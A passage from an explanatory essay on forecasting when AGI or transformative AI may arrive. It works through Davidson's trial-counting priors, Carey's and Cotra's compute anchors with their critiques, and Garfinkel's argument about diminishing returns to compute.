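His overall estimate started with a weight of 30% on each definition and 10% on AGI being impossible. He then shifted weight away from the versions that had made AGI before 2020 look likely. The result was 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%. The low end gives no weight to compute trials.

### Bringing the count up to date

Davidson's low-spending case allowed for about 770 compute trials between 2020 and 2036. Developers completed nearly that many in five years. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, and lists it as the largest known training run. That is almost 1,700 times as much as GPT-3, or about 750 trials. Epoch AI warns that the estimate relies on vague public statements by xAI, but an error of a factor of two would change the count by only about 70.

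Most of the surprise was in spending. Training Grok 4 cost around $490 million, according to *Grok 4 was one of the most expensive AI models to train*, a news item about Epoch AI's figures. Davidson expected spending to reach $100 million by 2036 in his low case and $1 billion in the central case of his overall estimate. By these figures, compute per dollar had improved about 16-fold since GPT-3, out of the 100-fold improvement he expected by 2036.

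His formula can now give a yearly chance for the present, although he didn't publish one. There had been about 4,840 failures by the time of Grok 4, so the next trial has a chance of one in about 11,000. The number of trials in a year depends on how fast the largest run grows:

| Growth of the largest run | Trials a year | Chance of AGI in the next year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
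| 4.5 times a year | about 150 | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1.5 times a year | about 40 | 0.4% | 3.6% |

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of about five each year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. That range gives yearly chances from 1.2% to 1.6%. Developers may have done larger runs since Grok 4 without disclosing them, but a run ten times larger than Grok 4's would add only 231 failures to a total of nearly 5,000 and leave the chance for a fast year at 1.3%.

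A fast year has 3.7 times the chance of a slow one, the same ratio as in the even-spread example, because both calculations measure progress in percentage increases of compute. The model is therefore not independent evidence that compute growth matters. If each calendar year counts as one trial instead, the chance for the next year is 0.27% whether or not compute grows. Counting trials in compute assumes the argument's main premise, and the formula then calculates the size of the effect.

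Davidson was undecided between the definitions. If all three get equal weight, and the number of researchers keeps growing by 11% a year, the chance for the next year is about 0.7% with fast compute growth and 0.4% with slow growth. The ratio between the two drops from 3.7 to 1.8. If time and research effort also matter, a slowdown in compute would lower the yearly chance by much less than it would if only compute counted.

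### Why more trials also mean more failures

In this model, each failed trial is a reason to think AGI is harder than it looked. Fast compute growth adds trials to the coming year, but if they all fail, there is more evidence that AGI is hard.

The second effect is currently small because Davidson's p for a compute trial is so low that a forecaster would expect thousands of failures anyway. After ten more years of fast growth without AGI, the chance of AGI in another fast year would fall from 1.4% to 1.2%.

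A more optimistic starting assumption raises the yearly chance less than proportionally, because the failures since 1956 count more heavily against it. If X is 1 instead of 5, each compute trial starts with five times the chance of success, but the yearly chance with fast growth is 2.4%, less than twice as high as before. The chance for a fast year cannot exceed about 3% for any choice of p, given one virtual success and a count that starts with a dollar of compute in 1956. If Davidson also gives some initial weight to AGI being impossible, raising p can lower the chance of AGI. With calendar-year trials and a 20% initial weight on "impossible", raising p from 1/100 to 1/10 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 6.3% to 5.9%, because the weight on "impossible" rises to 67%.

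If compute had always grown at the same rate, and past failures had come to outweigh the initial estimate, the yearly chance would not depend on that rate. Doubling the rate would double both this year's trials and the past failures, so after 70 years the yearly chance would be about 1 in 70 at any rate. The chance rises when compute grows faster than it used to. On Davidson's figures, the largest run grew about 1.9-fold a year between 1956 and 2020, which makes roughly 64 trials a year. Growth of 4.5-fold a year would more than double that number.

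Starting the count later raises the estimated chance because it includes fewer past failures. In one version, Davidson starts counting only when training runs pass 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, on the assumption that smaller runs had no chance of producing transformative AI. That leaves about 1,300 failures instead of 4,840, and with the same p, the chance in a year of fast compute growth rises to 2.0%.

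In the even-spread example, years of failure raise the yearly chance because the range has an end, whereas Davidson's formula has no point by which AGI must have arrived. He recommended an even spread over orders of magnitude to anyone confident that such a point exists. His own even-spread calculation, which leaves a 20% chance that the threshold lies beyond the range, puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 15% with low spending and 29% with high spending.

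### Objections to counting trials

Davidson's formula always gives the first trial the highest chance of success. But AGI researchers build on earlier work, and several abilities may have to come together, so the first years had practically no chance of success.

Davidson had three replies. First, a forecaster can start the count later, once success has become possible, although the chance would rise gradually rather than all at once. Second, a forecaster can model AGI as a set of separate tasks that all have to be finished. When Davidson did this, keeping the chance of success in the first 100 years the same, success in the early years became much less likely, but the 2036 estimate rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two tasks and 6.9% with a hundred. When he required the steps to come one after another, the yearly chance was again within a factor of two of the simple model after about fifty years.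 Third, he argued that the trials are only a convenient way to spread probability over the total effort AGI needs. Another reasonable spread, with the same views about difficulty and past failure, should change the result by less than a factor of two. He admitted that this last argument wasn't conclusive.

The second reply works only for someone who has no idea how many tasks remain. Davidson's model of separate tasks allows for the possibility that only one is left. The forecast falls quickly if you know that more remain. For example, with Laplace's p of 1/2 for each task, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20% with one task left, 4% with two and 0.8% with three. So Besiroglu, who thinks several "unlocks" are still to come, could accept Davidson's mathematics and still get a much lower number. But those figures depend on the tasks being completely independent. If researchers had already finished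 997 tasks out of 1,000, the last three would still count as hard in the calculation, although most people would take the 997 successes as a good sign.

A reader commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* objected that a "first trial" has no clear boundaries and, the reader thought, no sensible probability either. Davidson's method partly answers this. He chose p, the first trial's chance of success, to match a chance of success over decades, such as 25% in the first century. Cutting a year into months gives twelve times as many trials, each with about a twelfth of the chance, so the forecast stays the same wherever the boundaries are drawn. But the 25% is still a judgment based on a handful of loosely similar projects.

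Davidson also deliberately left out what people can see AI doing, because he wanted the model to give a starting point that a forecaster could then adjust. In 2021 he thought near-term estimates should mostly be adjusted downwards, since AI was plainly some way from running a company or doing scientific research. The simplest correction was to assume that AGI would not arrive by 2025, which cut his central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%.

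That correction has since come true, but 4.6% isn't a good estimate for today because it uses his 2021 forecast for compute. His central case assumed about 1,000 compute trials from 2020 to 2036, and some 750 of them had been used up by the time of Grok 4. Spreading the rest over the eleven years from 2026 would mean compute growth of only about 26% a year. The evidence he excluded has changed too. His formula counts anything short of AGI as another failure, so AI's recent results in mathematics don't affect it. A forecaster who takes those results as a sign that AGI is near should adjust his starting point upwards.

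## Estimates of how much compute would be enough

Counting trials doesn't require knowing how much compute AGI needs. Forecasters who try to estimate that amount usually start from the human brain, the only known example of general intelligence, and work out how much computing it took to produce a brain.

### Carey's three milestones

In 2018, Carey picked out three amounts of compute, measured in petaflop/s-days, that might be enough for AGI. One petaflop/s-day is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP.

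His first milestone was the compute needed to simulate a human brain through 18 years of childhood. The estimates he used for one second of brain activity ranged from 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, depending largely on how much biological detail the simulation includes. The median, 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, is roughly the compute needed to model the electrical behaviour of every neuron. Over 18 years, the median gives about 7 million petaflop/s-days (6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP), and the full range is 200 to 7 × 10<sup>13</sup> petaflop/s-days (2 × 10<sup>22</sup> to 6 × 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP).

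The second milestone allows for AI learning more slowly than people do. AlphaGo Zero played about 2.5 million games of Go before it became superhuman. At an hour a game, a person would need nearly 300 years to play that many. Simulating a brain for that long takes about 9 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP on the median estimate.

For the third, Carey used an estimate that Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) of the compute needed to rerun the evolution of nervous systems. They gave each of the world's 10<sup>19</sup> insects as many neurons as a fruit fly, added a factor of ten for other animals, and got 10<sup>25</sup> neurons. Simulating those for a billion years takes 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP if each neuron needs one operation a second, and 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> if each needs ten billion. They thought the simulation would be out of reach even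 after another century of Moore's law, unless clever search could reduce the compute needed by perhaps thirty orders of magnitude. Carey guessed that AGI would be much easier, because human designers supply most of the algorithm that evolution had to find by trial and error.

### When AI passed the childhood milestone

Carey expected the largest training run to pass the median childhood milestone within 3.5 years, by about the start of 2022, if the trend held. The trend didn't hold. PaLM, a Google language model of 2022, took about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, less than a two-hundredth of the milestone. The first model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in Epoch AI's data is xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. Grok 4 followed later that year with about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which is within the estimate's margin of error of the 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> milestone. The largest run therefore reached the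 milestone in 2025, about three and a half years late. Between AlphaGo Zero and Grok 4, the largest known run doubled about every eight months, not every 3.5 months as Carey had assumed.

The 300-year milestone is 18 times larger than Grok 4's training run. If the largest run keeps growing about fivefold a year, it will reach that size in the first half of 2027, though that may be too early. Very large runs tie up a company's chips for months, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains, and developers have found cheaper ways to improve models they have already trained. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP each, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's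 Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, that figure includes reinforcement learning. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and that a larger run planned for January 2027 would take about 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup>. That would be a sixth of the 300-year milestone, which would push the date into 2028 unless another company gets there first.

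AI passed the childhood milestone without transforming the economy, but this is only limited evidence against the estimate. Carey claimed that an AI could learn what an eighteen-year-old can if it had that much compute, similar data, similar built-in knowledge and an equally efficient algorithm. Developers have met only the compute condition. By Cotra's calculation, GPT-3 trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes, so there was no reason to expect it to learn like a child. The milestone is also only the median of a range covering more than eleven orders of magnitude, and AlphaGo Zero had passed the bottom of that range before Carey wrote.

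*On AI and Compute* argued in 2019 that Carey's figures were too high, because they measure the compute needed to simulate a physical brain rather than the useful computation the brain does. It preferred estimates of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second, based on comparing small parts of the brain with programs that do similar jobs, and it put the compute needed for human-level AI somewhere around the 18-year and 300-year milestones. At 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second, those milestones fall to about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. GPT-4 probably passed the lower one in 2023, and Grok-3 passed the upper one in 2025.

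The post also predicted that once compute passed these levels, everyone would have to wait for better algorithms. This makes the estimate almost impossible to refute, since people can blame any failure on the algorithms. An estimate is testable only if it specifies which algorithms it assumes.

### The biological anchors report

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. She dealt with later improvements separately. Her report compares the training of an AI with several biological processes, which she calls anchors, and gives each a weight. The weights below are hers, and the medians come from Epoch AI's guide to the report:

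| Anchor | What sets the amount of compute | Median, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model that gets useful feedback within about 17 minutes | 10<sup>32</sup> | 20% |
| Genome | A model with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
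| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10<sup>37</sup> | 15% |
| Evolution | All animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Cotra raised this by a factor of about 1,000, partly because AI systems need far more data than people do. She still thought the anchor unlikely, because if so little compute were enough, companies would have been passing up an enormous profit.

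The three neural network anchors carry 65% of the weight and share one formula:

> training compute = F × H × K × P<sup>α</sup>

F is the compute the model uses per second of experience, which Cotra put at about 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain. P is the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the model, about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup>. K and α describe how the number of training examples grows with model size. H, the horizon, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse.

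Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, but one that learns to carry out long projects might have to wait months for it. If the model needs one example for each adjustable number, a simpler assumption than the one in Cotra's report, lengthening the horizon from 30 seconds to a year raises the total compute from about 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP to about 10<sup>38</sup>.

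To estimate how much computing evolution did, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm, at 10,000 FLOP per second. With 10<sup>21</sup> ancestors alive at a time, that makes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP per second, the bottom of Shulman and Bostrom's range. Cotra also used the result of this calculation as her upper limit, and the last row of the table covers anything above it.

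Cotra then adjusted for the fact that nobody had yet built a transformative model. She gave no probability to amounts below 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the size of the largest training run of 2019, and reduced the probability of amounts up to 10<sup>27</sup>, reasoning that some company would probably have paid for such a run if it were enough. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and very little from most of the others.

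### From amounts to dates

Cotra projected three trends to estimate when developers could afford each amount of compute. She expected the price of compute to halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between anchors.

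The result was an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. These figures imply an average yearly chance of 2.7% between 2030 and 2050, and 1.7% between 2050 and 2100. Slower growth in compute is one reason for the fall. Another is that, if transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2050, the anchors that require less compute were probably wrong and those that require more deserve more weight. Cotra also assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if it needed more compute than evolution had used.

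Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her forecast earlier, to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Epoch AI lists her new median as 2040. She had adopted a less demanding definition of transformative AI, come to think that short-horizon training might be enough, and seen AI improve faster than she expected. The new figures imply a yearly chance of about 4.4% from 2030 to 2036, 6.4% from 2036 to 2040, and 2.2% in the 2040s, so the chance rises and then falls, as the threshold argument predicts. Because this was her personal forecast, it is evidence of what she believed and not a separate test of the argument.

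### Which inputs were wrong

When the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's report in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, he no longer found a median in the 2050s plausible. He drew on John Crox's comparison of her forecasts with Epoch AI's later data. Cotra's forecasts of spending and the price of compute were close, but she did not account for training runs getting longer. She made a large mistake about algorithms, expecting them to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 3.

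Overall, she had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. That is 1.03 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.56, and algorithms account for about three-quarters of the difference.

Cotra based her estimate mainly on Hernandez and Brown's work on image recognition, the only recent measurement she knew of. She then lowered the estimate because she suspected that progress on a narrow benchmark would be faster than progress towards transformative AI. Later research found instead that methods for the hardest tasks improve much faster than methods for old, easy tasks, which leave little room for improvement. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other. The blogger Nostalgebraist criticized this, but his main objection was that the forecast depended on Moore's law continuing.

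Anthropic's recent models also suggest that algorithms matter a great deal. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports the company's pretraining loss over time, which measures how badly its models predict text. The loss has kept falling, even though most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less compute to train than Grok-3 did at the start of 2025.

With the corrected growth rates, Alexander reports a forecast of AGI around 2030. That date comes from a 2023 model in which Davidson extended Cotra's method to include AI speeding up its own development, so it isn't purely a correction of her report. But her anchors can be compared with the new rates directly. Grok 4 took 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2025. If algorithms had become three times as efficient in each of the five years since 2020, that was worth about 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This is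 already above the lifetime anchor's median. Starting from the middle of 2025, effective compute would reach the others in these years:

| Anchor | Growing 10.7 times a year | Growing 3.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 2028 | 2030 |
| Genome | 2029 | 2032 |
| Medium horizon | 2030 | 2035 |
| Long horizon | 2033 | 2039 |
| Evolution | 2037 | 2046 |

The last two dates in the fast column are unrealistic. Reaching the long-horizon anchor by 2033 would require a training run about 20,000 times larger than Grok 4's. The earlier dates are more believable. If they hold, training runs will reach three anchors, to which Cotra gives a combined weight of 60%, within about five years of Grok 4.

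Alexander also thinks events have narrowed the range of plausible anchors. AI can already do tasks that take people hours without being transformative, so he rules out the anchor for horizons of seconds. He also doubts that AGI needs horizons of years, since people can split most long projects into shorter parts. This seems to mix up two kinds of horizon. Cotra's is the delay before a model gets useful feedback in training, while Alexander means the length of task a finished model can do. If models that learned mostly by predicting the next word can now do a day's work, that is some evidence for the short-horizon anchor.

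### Does the brain tell engineers anything?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, the report's best-known critic, rejected the whole approach in an essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He argued that the brain shows some algorithm can produce general intelligence with a certain amount of computation. Engineers will use a different algorithm, which may need far more or far less. A weighted average of the anchors won't give a useful estimate if none of them is related to the amount engineers need. He also expected a change of method that couldn't be represented as a steady gain in efficiency. Similarly, no amount of money would have bought a working aeroplane in 1900, but people were building them by 1920.

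Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did because he thought researchers would find a better method long before the existing one succeeded in the 2050s. *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 account of the dispute on Astral Codex Ten, mentions that Yudkowsky had offered a bet at even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. So far his dates look better than Cotra's, but his reasoning has held up less well according to Alexander, who sees no change of method since 2020 big enough to disrupt the scaling trends. Yudkowsky's reasoning would look better if reasoning models counted as such a change.

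In an imagined dialogue in *Bio Anchors*, which is Alexander's paraphrase and not Yudkowsky's own words, the report's side says the same method would also have given a date around 2050 in earlier years. Yudkowsky answers that two years before the end of the world, somebody will still be publishing a biological estimate of "30 years away". Cotra's 2020 estimate was indeed 30 years away, but her 2022 median was 18 years away and Alexander's corrected figure is about four. The estimated time remaining has fallen much faster than the years have passed, whereas Yudkowsky's joke predicts that it would stay at 30 years. Revisions this large also suggest that the first estimate was unreliable.

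A less famous but possibly more damaging objection concerns how Cotra judged the gap between AI algorithms and the brain. She did this partly by comparing other inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* relays a point from the commenter David Schneider-Joseph that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. If so, there is no particular reason to count algorithmic progress from 2020. At Cotra's own slow rate of progress, starting twenty years earlier would lower the compute requirement by two or three orders of magnitude. She also checked her framework against the AI of the time, and found that models should be somewhat more capable than bees and less capable than mice. That seemed consistent with what she saw, but it is hard to imagine a result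 that would have been clearly inconsistent.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the foundation where Cotra worked, defended the report as a way to set limits on AI timelines rather than estimate them precisely. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific weaknesses people had pointed out to him but still thought the method was useful for setting those limits. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he added that most of Yudkowsky's criticism targeted assumptions the report doesn't make about how people will build transformative AI.

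The argument about yearly chances needs only a rough idea of which orders of magnitude deserve weight, so upper and lower limits on the compute required are enough. The biological anchors help more with the upper limit than the lower. It is hard to believe that AI needs more computation than the whole of evolution, given how wasteful evolution was, and Cotra put only 10% on it. The lower limit comes mainly from training runs that have already failed to produce transformative AI, and doesn't depend on biology. The two limits are about twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute apart.

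Cotra's probabilities can also be used in the formula for the yearly chance. She gave about 50% to 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP being enough with 2020 algorithms. Effective compute reached 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP in 2025. Suppose, as a guess, that 10% of her total probability lay below that level and the other 40 percentage points were spread evenly over the six orders of magnitude from 10<sup>29</sup> to 10<sup>35</sup>. Each order of magnitude then has 6.7%, or 7.4% after dividing by the 90% probability that more than 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP is needed. The yearly chance is about 7.6% if effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, and 4.1% if it grows 3.6-fold. Her actual distribution isn't even, so the chance would start lower and peak as effective compute passed the short- and medium-horizon anchors, around 2028 to 2031 at the faster rate.

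## Whether fast compute growth shows that returns are weak

On the threshold argument, every tenfold increase in compute counts as progress towards transformative AI. In response to OpenAI's 2018 figures, Garfinkel said that each tenfold increase might be worth less than people had assumed.

Before OpenAI published the figures, researchers had a rough idea of how much AI had improved since 2012 and of how much compute had gone into it. The figures showed that they had greatly underestimated the compute, but revealed no additional improvement. So each unit of compute had produced less improvement than researchers had thought.

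Garfinkel added that people who had underestimated the growth of compute had also overestimated how long it could last, since such fast growth soon runs into limits of money and hardware. If compute was one of the main causes of progress, as OpenAI's researchers believed, Garfinkel expected progress to slow fairly soon unless something major changed, and people to be underwhelmed by how far AI had come by then. Rohin Shah, who summarised the post in *Alignment Newsletter 38* (2018), described the argument more bluntly as evidence against near-term AGI.

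### The update in numbers

Suppose AI's abilities rose by ten points on some scale between 2012 and 2018, and transformative AI requires another ten. A forecaster attributes the whole gain to compute. She first believes that compute grew by two orders of magnitude over those six years, then learns that it grew by five. Suppose also that developers run short of money once compute is seven orders of magnitude above its 2012 level, and that compute then grows by a factor of only 1.5 a year.

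| | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| Compute growth, 2012–2018 (orders of magnitude) | 2 | 5 |
| Gain in ability per order of magnitude | 5 points | 2 points |
| Orders of magnitude needed for the next ten points | 2 | 5 |
| Orders of magnitude left before growth slows | 5 | 2 |
| Gain in ability before growth slows | 25 points | 4 points |
| Time until the next ten points | 6 years | about 19 years |

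After the news, fast growth lasts only another 2.4 years and adds four points. The other six points require three more orders of magnitude of compute, which take 17 years at the slow rate. Either weaker returns or the lower ceiling alone would have cut the gain before the slowdown from 25 points to ten, and together they cut it to four.

The news delays the date only because compute growth slows. If compute kept growing at its old pace, the next ten points would take six years, as the last ten did, however much compute went into them.

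Suppose the forecaster had spread her probability for the threshold evenly over the next ten orders of magnitude of compute, and had chosen ten by judging how far AI still had to go. If each order of magnitude produces only two-fifths as much progress as she thought, she should stretch the range to 25. Her chance for a fast year stays at 3.3%, because compute is growing 2.5 times as fast as she thought (in orders of magnitude) through a range 2.5 times as long. Her chance for a slow year falls from 1.8% to 0.7%. Garfinkel's argument is therefore a reason to lower the yearly chance after a slowdown, which widens the gap between fast and slow years.

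Whitfill and colleagues forecast time horizons with a formula that has the same logic:

> future growth in time horizon = (past growth in time horizon ÷ past growth in compute) × future growth in compute

If past compute growth was twice as high as estimated, in orders of magnitude, any given future increase in compute would yield half as much progress. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the formula gives 2033 instead of 2029 as the year when AI can complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate. The forecast assumes that AI can't greatly speed up its own development without more compute.

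### Fields where rising research spending is bad news

Garfinkel saw the pessimistic reading as something like the default, because people in other fields nearly always treat fast-growing research inputs as a warning. His example was "Eroom's law" in drug discovery ("Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards). According to Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Research tools improved enormously over the same period, and the cost of DNA sequencing fell even faster than Moore's law predicts. But regulators approved only 20 to 30 drugs a year until about 2010. Approvals have roughly doubled since, partly because companies turned to rare diseases.

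Part of Scannell's explanation doesn't apply easily to AI. Effective drugs become very cheap when their patents expire, and new drugs for the same diseases have to compete with them. This pushes companies towards diseases that have resisted treatment for a century.

Another part of his argument might carry over to AI. He argues that a laboratory test that accurately predicts which drugs will help patients is generally worth more than the ability to test tens or even hundreds of times as many drugs. Companies have already used good tests to find the easier drugs, and the remaining diseases tend to have bad tests. Reinforcement learning also requires a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. If developers use up the tasks that are easy to check, extra compute may improve performance less on the rest.

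Garfinkel also cited an early version of *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper reports that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* similarly reports that research on corn and soybean yields has grown at least sixfold, yet yields are not improving any faster.

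Chips show, though, that progress can continue for decades despite falling returns. Output per researcher fell by about 7% a year, but chip density still grew by 35% a year for half a century because companies kept hiring researchers. AI differs in how fast its input has grown. Chip research grew 18-fold in about 43 years, whereas the compute in the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold in under six years, so the chip industry could sustain its slower growth for much longer.

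Further evidence comes from AI research itself. Clancy describes a 2020 master's thesis in which Besiroglu compared the number of people publishing on machine learning with progress on standard tests. In computer vision, the number of researchers grew about tenfold while the rate of progress stayed about the same, and he found a similar pattern in language processing. The thesis measures returns to researchers, not compute, and predates most large language models.

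Some economists doubt that research has become less productive. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* describes work by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who counted patents instead of inferring the number of ideas from economic growth. They found that American companies file at least as many patents per dollar of research as in 1977, and three times as many breakthrough patents. On this view, companies still have good ideas but find it harder to profit from them. The objection matters less for chips, because transistor density measures technical progress directly.

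The choice of scale can also make returns look worse than they are. In Clancy's illustration, cooks who invent one recipe a year enlarge a collection of ten by 10% but a collection of 100 by only 1%, so the growth rate falls even though they invent as many recipes as before. There is no agreed unit for measuring AI ability, so returns to compute that look weak on one scale may look steady on another.

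### Capability, compute and algorithms

The difficulty of measuring ability is central to the reply in *On AI and Compute*, which a forum user called johncrox wrote in 2019. The post starts from a rough equation:

> capability = compute × algorithms

If compute is higher than everyone thought, either AI is more capable than it looked or its algorithms are worse. At first, johncrox thought AI must be more capable. Garfinkel in effect concluded that the algorithms must be worse, since he took AI's capability as known. His conclusion makes sense if people can judge capability accurately, and johncrox conceded that it was probably the right default, with some room to revise capability upwards.

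The equation is about levels, but a forecaster also needs to know how fast each factor is growing. Suppose effective compute rose by six orders of magnitude. If physical compute supplied five of them rather than two, algorithms supplied only one rather than four, and much less progress will remain once growth in physical compute slows. Hernandez and Brown's figures for 2012 to 2018, 1.4 orders of magnitude from algorithms and 5.5 from compute, fit the more pessimistic case, in which compute supplied most of the rise, though they probably miss much of the algorithmic progress.

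A better reply to Garfinkel is that the rate of return might not matter. If some absolute amount of compute is enough for human-level AI, what matters is whether developers will reach it before growth stops. Based on the number of neurons in the cortex, johncrox put AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, at about the level of a blackbird. One would expect modest results from that much compute, and results could become much more impressive as compute approaches the human level.

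One commenter took the comparison as bad news for AI because blackbirds seemed vastly more impressive than AlphaZero. A blackbird copes with the real world and has to learn the most important things without millions of practice games. If the same compute produces a blackbird in nature but a board-game player in AI, the algorithms need a lot of work. In reply, johncrox compared training to evolution, which also took a huge number of trials, and the trained program to the bird that evolution produced. This analogy makes AlphaZero's millions of games look less wasteful, but it also means that a bird's lifetime is a poor guide to how much compute training needs.

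### What researchers' impressions already contain

Another commenter asked johncrox whether Garfinkel would be right if people knew what human-level AI would have to be able to do, and trusted that knowledge more than any estimate of the brain's compute. In reply, johncrox said yes, as long as researchers had already known roughly how good AI was and how fast it was improving.

The observed rate of progress already includes the effect of compute. Someone who extrapolated from the results of 2012 to 2018 was therefore assuming, perhaps unknowingly, that compute would keep growing just as fast. OpenAI's figures gave that person no reason to expect faster progress, but did give good reason to worry about what would happen when the growth ended. The commenter therefore thought that people who had extrapolated without knowing about compute should move their forecasts later. People who had already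 allowed for the end of the growth had nothing to revise.

The two also disagreed about how well researchers can judge progress. johncrox could say only that GPT-2, a language model, was much more impressive than AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft*. The commenter thought researchers look more closely at how a result was achieved. Uber, for example, had reported a very high score on the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, but many researchers weren't impressed because of the assumptions built into its algorithm.

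So Garfinkel's reading is right for forecasters who judge the remaining distance by extrapolating progress, while the optimistic reading is right for those who have independent evidence of the compute threshold. In the numerical example, the forecaster measured the distance in ability, and the news moved her forecast of transformative AI from six years away to 19. Suppose she had instead known that the threshold was seven orders of magnitude above the 2012 level. Before the news, she would have expected the remaining five orders of magnitude to take 15 years. After it, she would have expected the remaining two to take 2.4 years.

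A forecaster's evidence about the threshold can't come from how well AI is doing, or she would have to revise her estimate of the threshold too. Estimates based on the brain don't depend on AI's performance, but they vary so widely that most forecasters in 2018 should probably have leaned towards Garfinkel's view. Even the optimistic reading mostly moves the date forward.

### What happened after 2018

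Garfinkel was right that the trend couldn't last. *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings in the previous three years. Staying on the trend would have required a training run about 100 times larger than GPT-3's, costing $200 million to $1.5 billion. *Transformative AI and Compute [Summary]* gives a doubling time of 6.2 months for 2012 to mid-2021, nearly twice OpenAI's figure of 3.4 months. The longer-run pace has been closer to 6.2 months than to 3.4. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the doubling time for the training compute of leading language models since 2020 at 5.2 months.

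Garfinkel's expectation that people would be underwhelmed has proved much less accurate. The largest training runs barely grew between 2018 and 2021, yet GPT-3 came out in that period. His reasoning also applies in reverse: if compute grows less than expected and progress continues anyway, each unit of compute must be contributing more than people thought.

GPT-3 took only about twice as much compute to train as AlphaGo Zero, but it could write passable text on almost any subject, while AlphaGo Zero could only play Go. The difference came mostly from the task and data OpenAI used to train GPT-3, so past returns to compute in board games were a poor guide to returns in language.

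Something similar may have happened with reasoning models. Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of ability. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with six points a year for models without reasoning. If training compute grew fivefold a year throughout, the gain from each tenfold increase in training compute rose from about nine points to 20. This overstates the contribution of training compute, because reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question.

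These gains count against Garfinkel's forecast, but they give little support to the idea that reaching a known threshold of compute is enough to produce human-level AI. By 2025, training runs had probably passed both of the brain-based milestones that johncrox favoured, without producing human-level AI.

Garfinkel's point about sustainability applies as much now as it did in 2018. Anyone who extrapolates from AI's progress since 2020 assumes that training compute will keep growing about fivefold a year, or that better methods will compensate for slower growth.

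## How long compute can keep growing this fast

The training compute of leading language models grows fivefold a year, faster than the world's supply of AI compute. A training run can't use more chips than exist, so this growth would eventually have to slow even if money and electricity were unlimited.

Epoch AI updated most of the figures below in November 2026. The two figures for OpenAI and the world's chips come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

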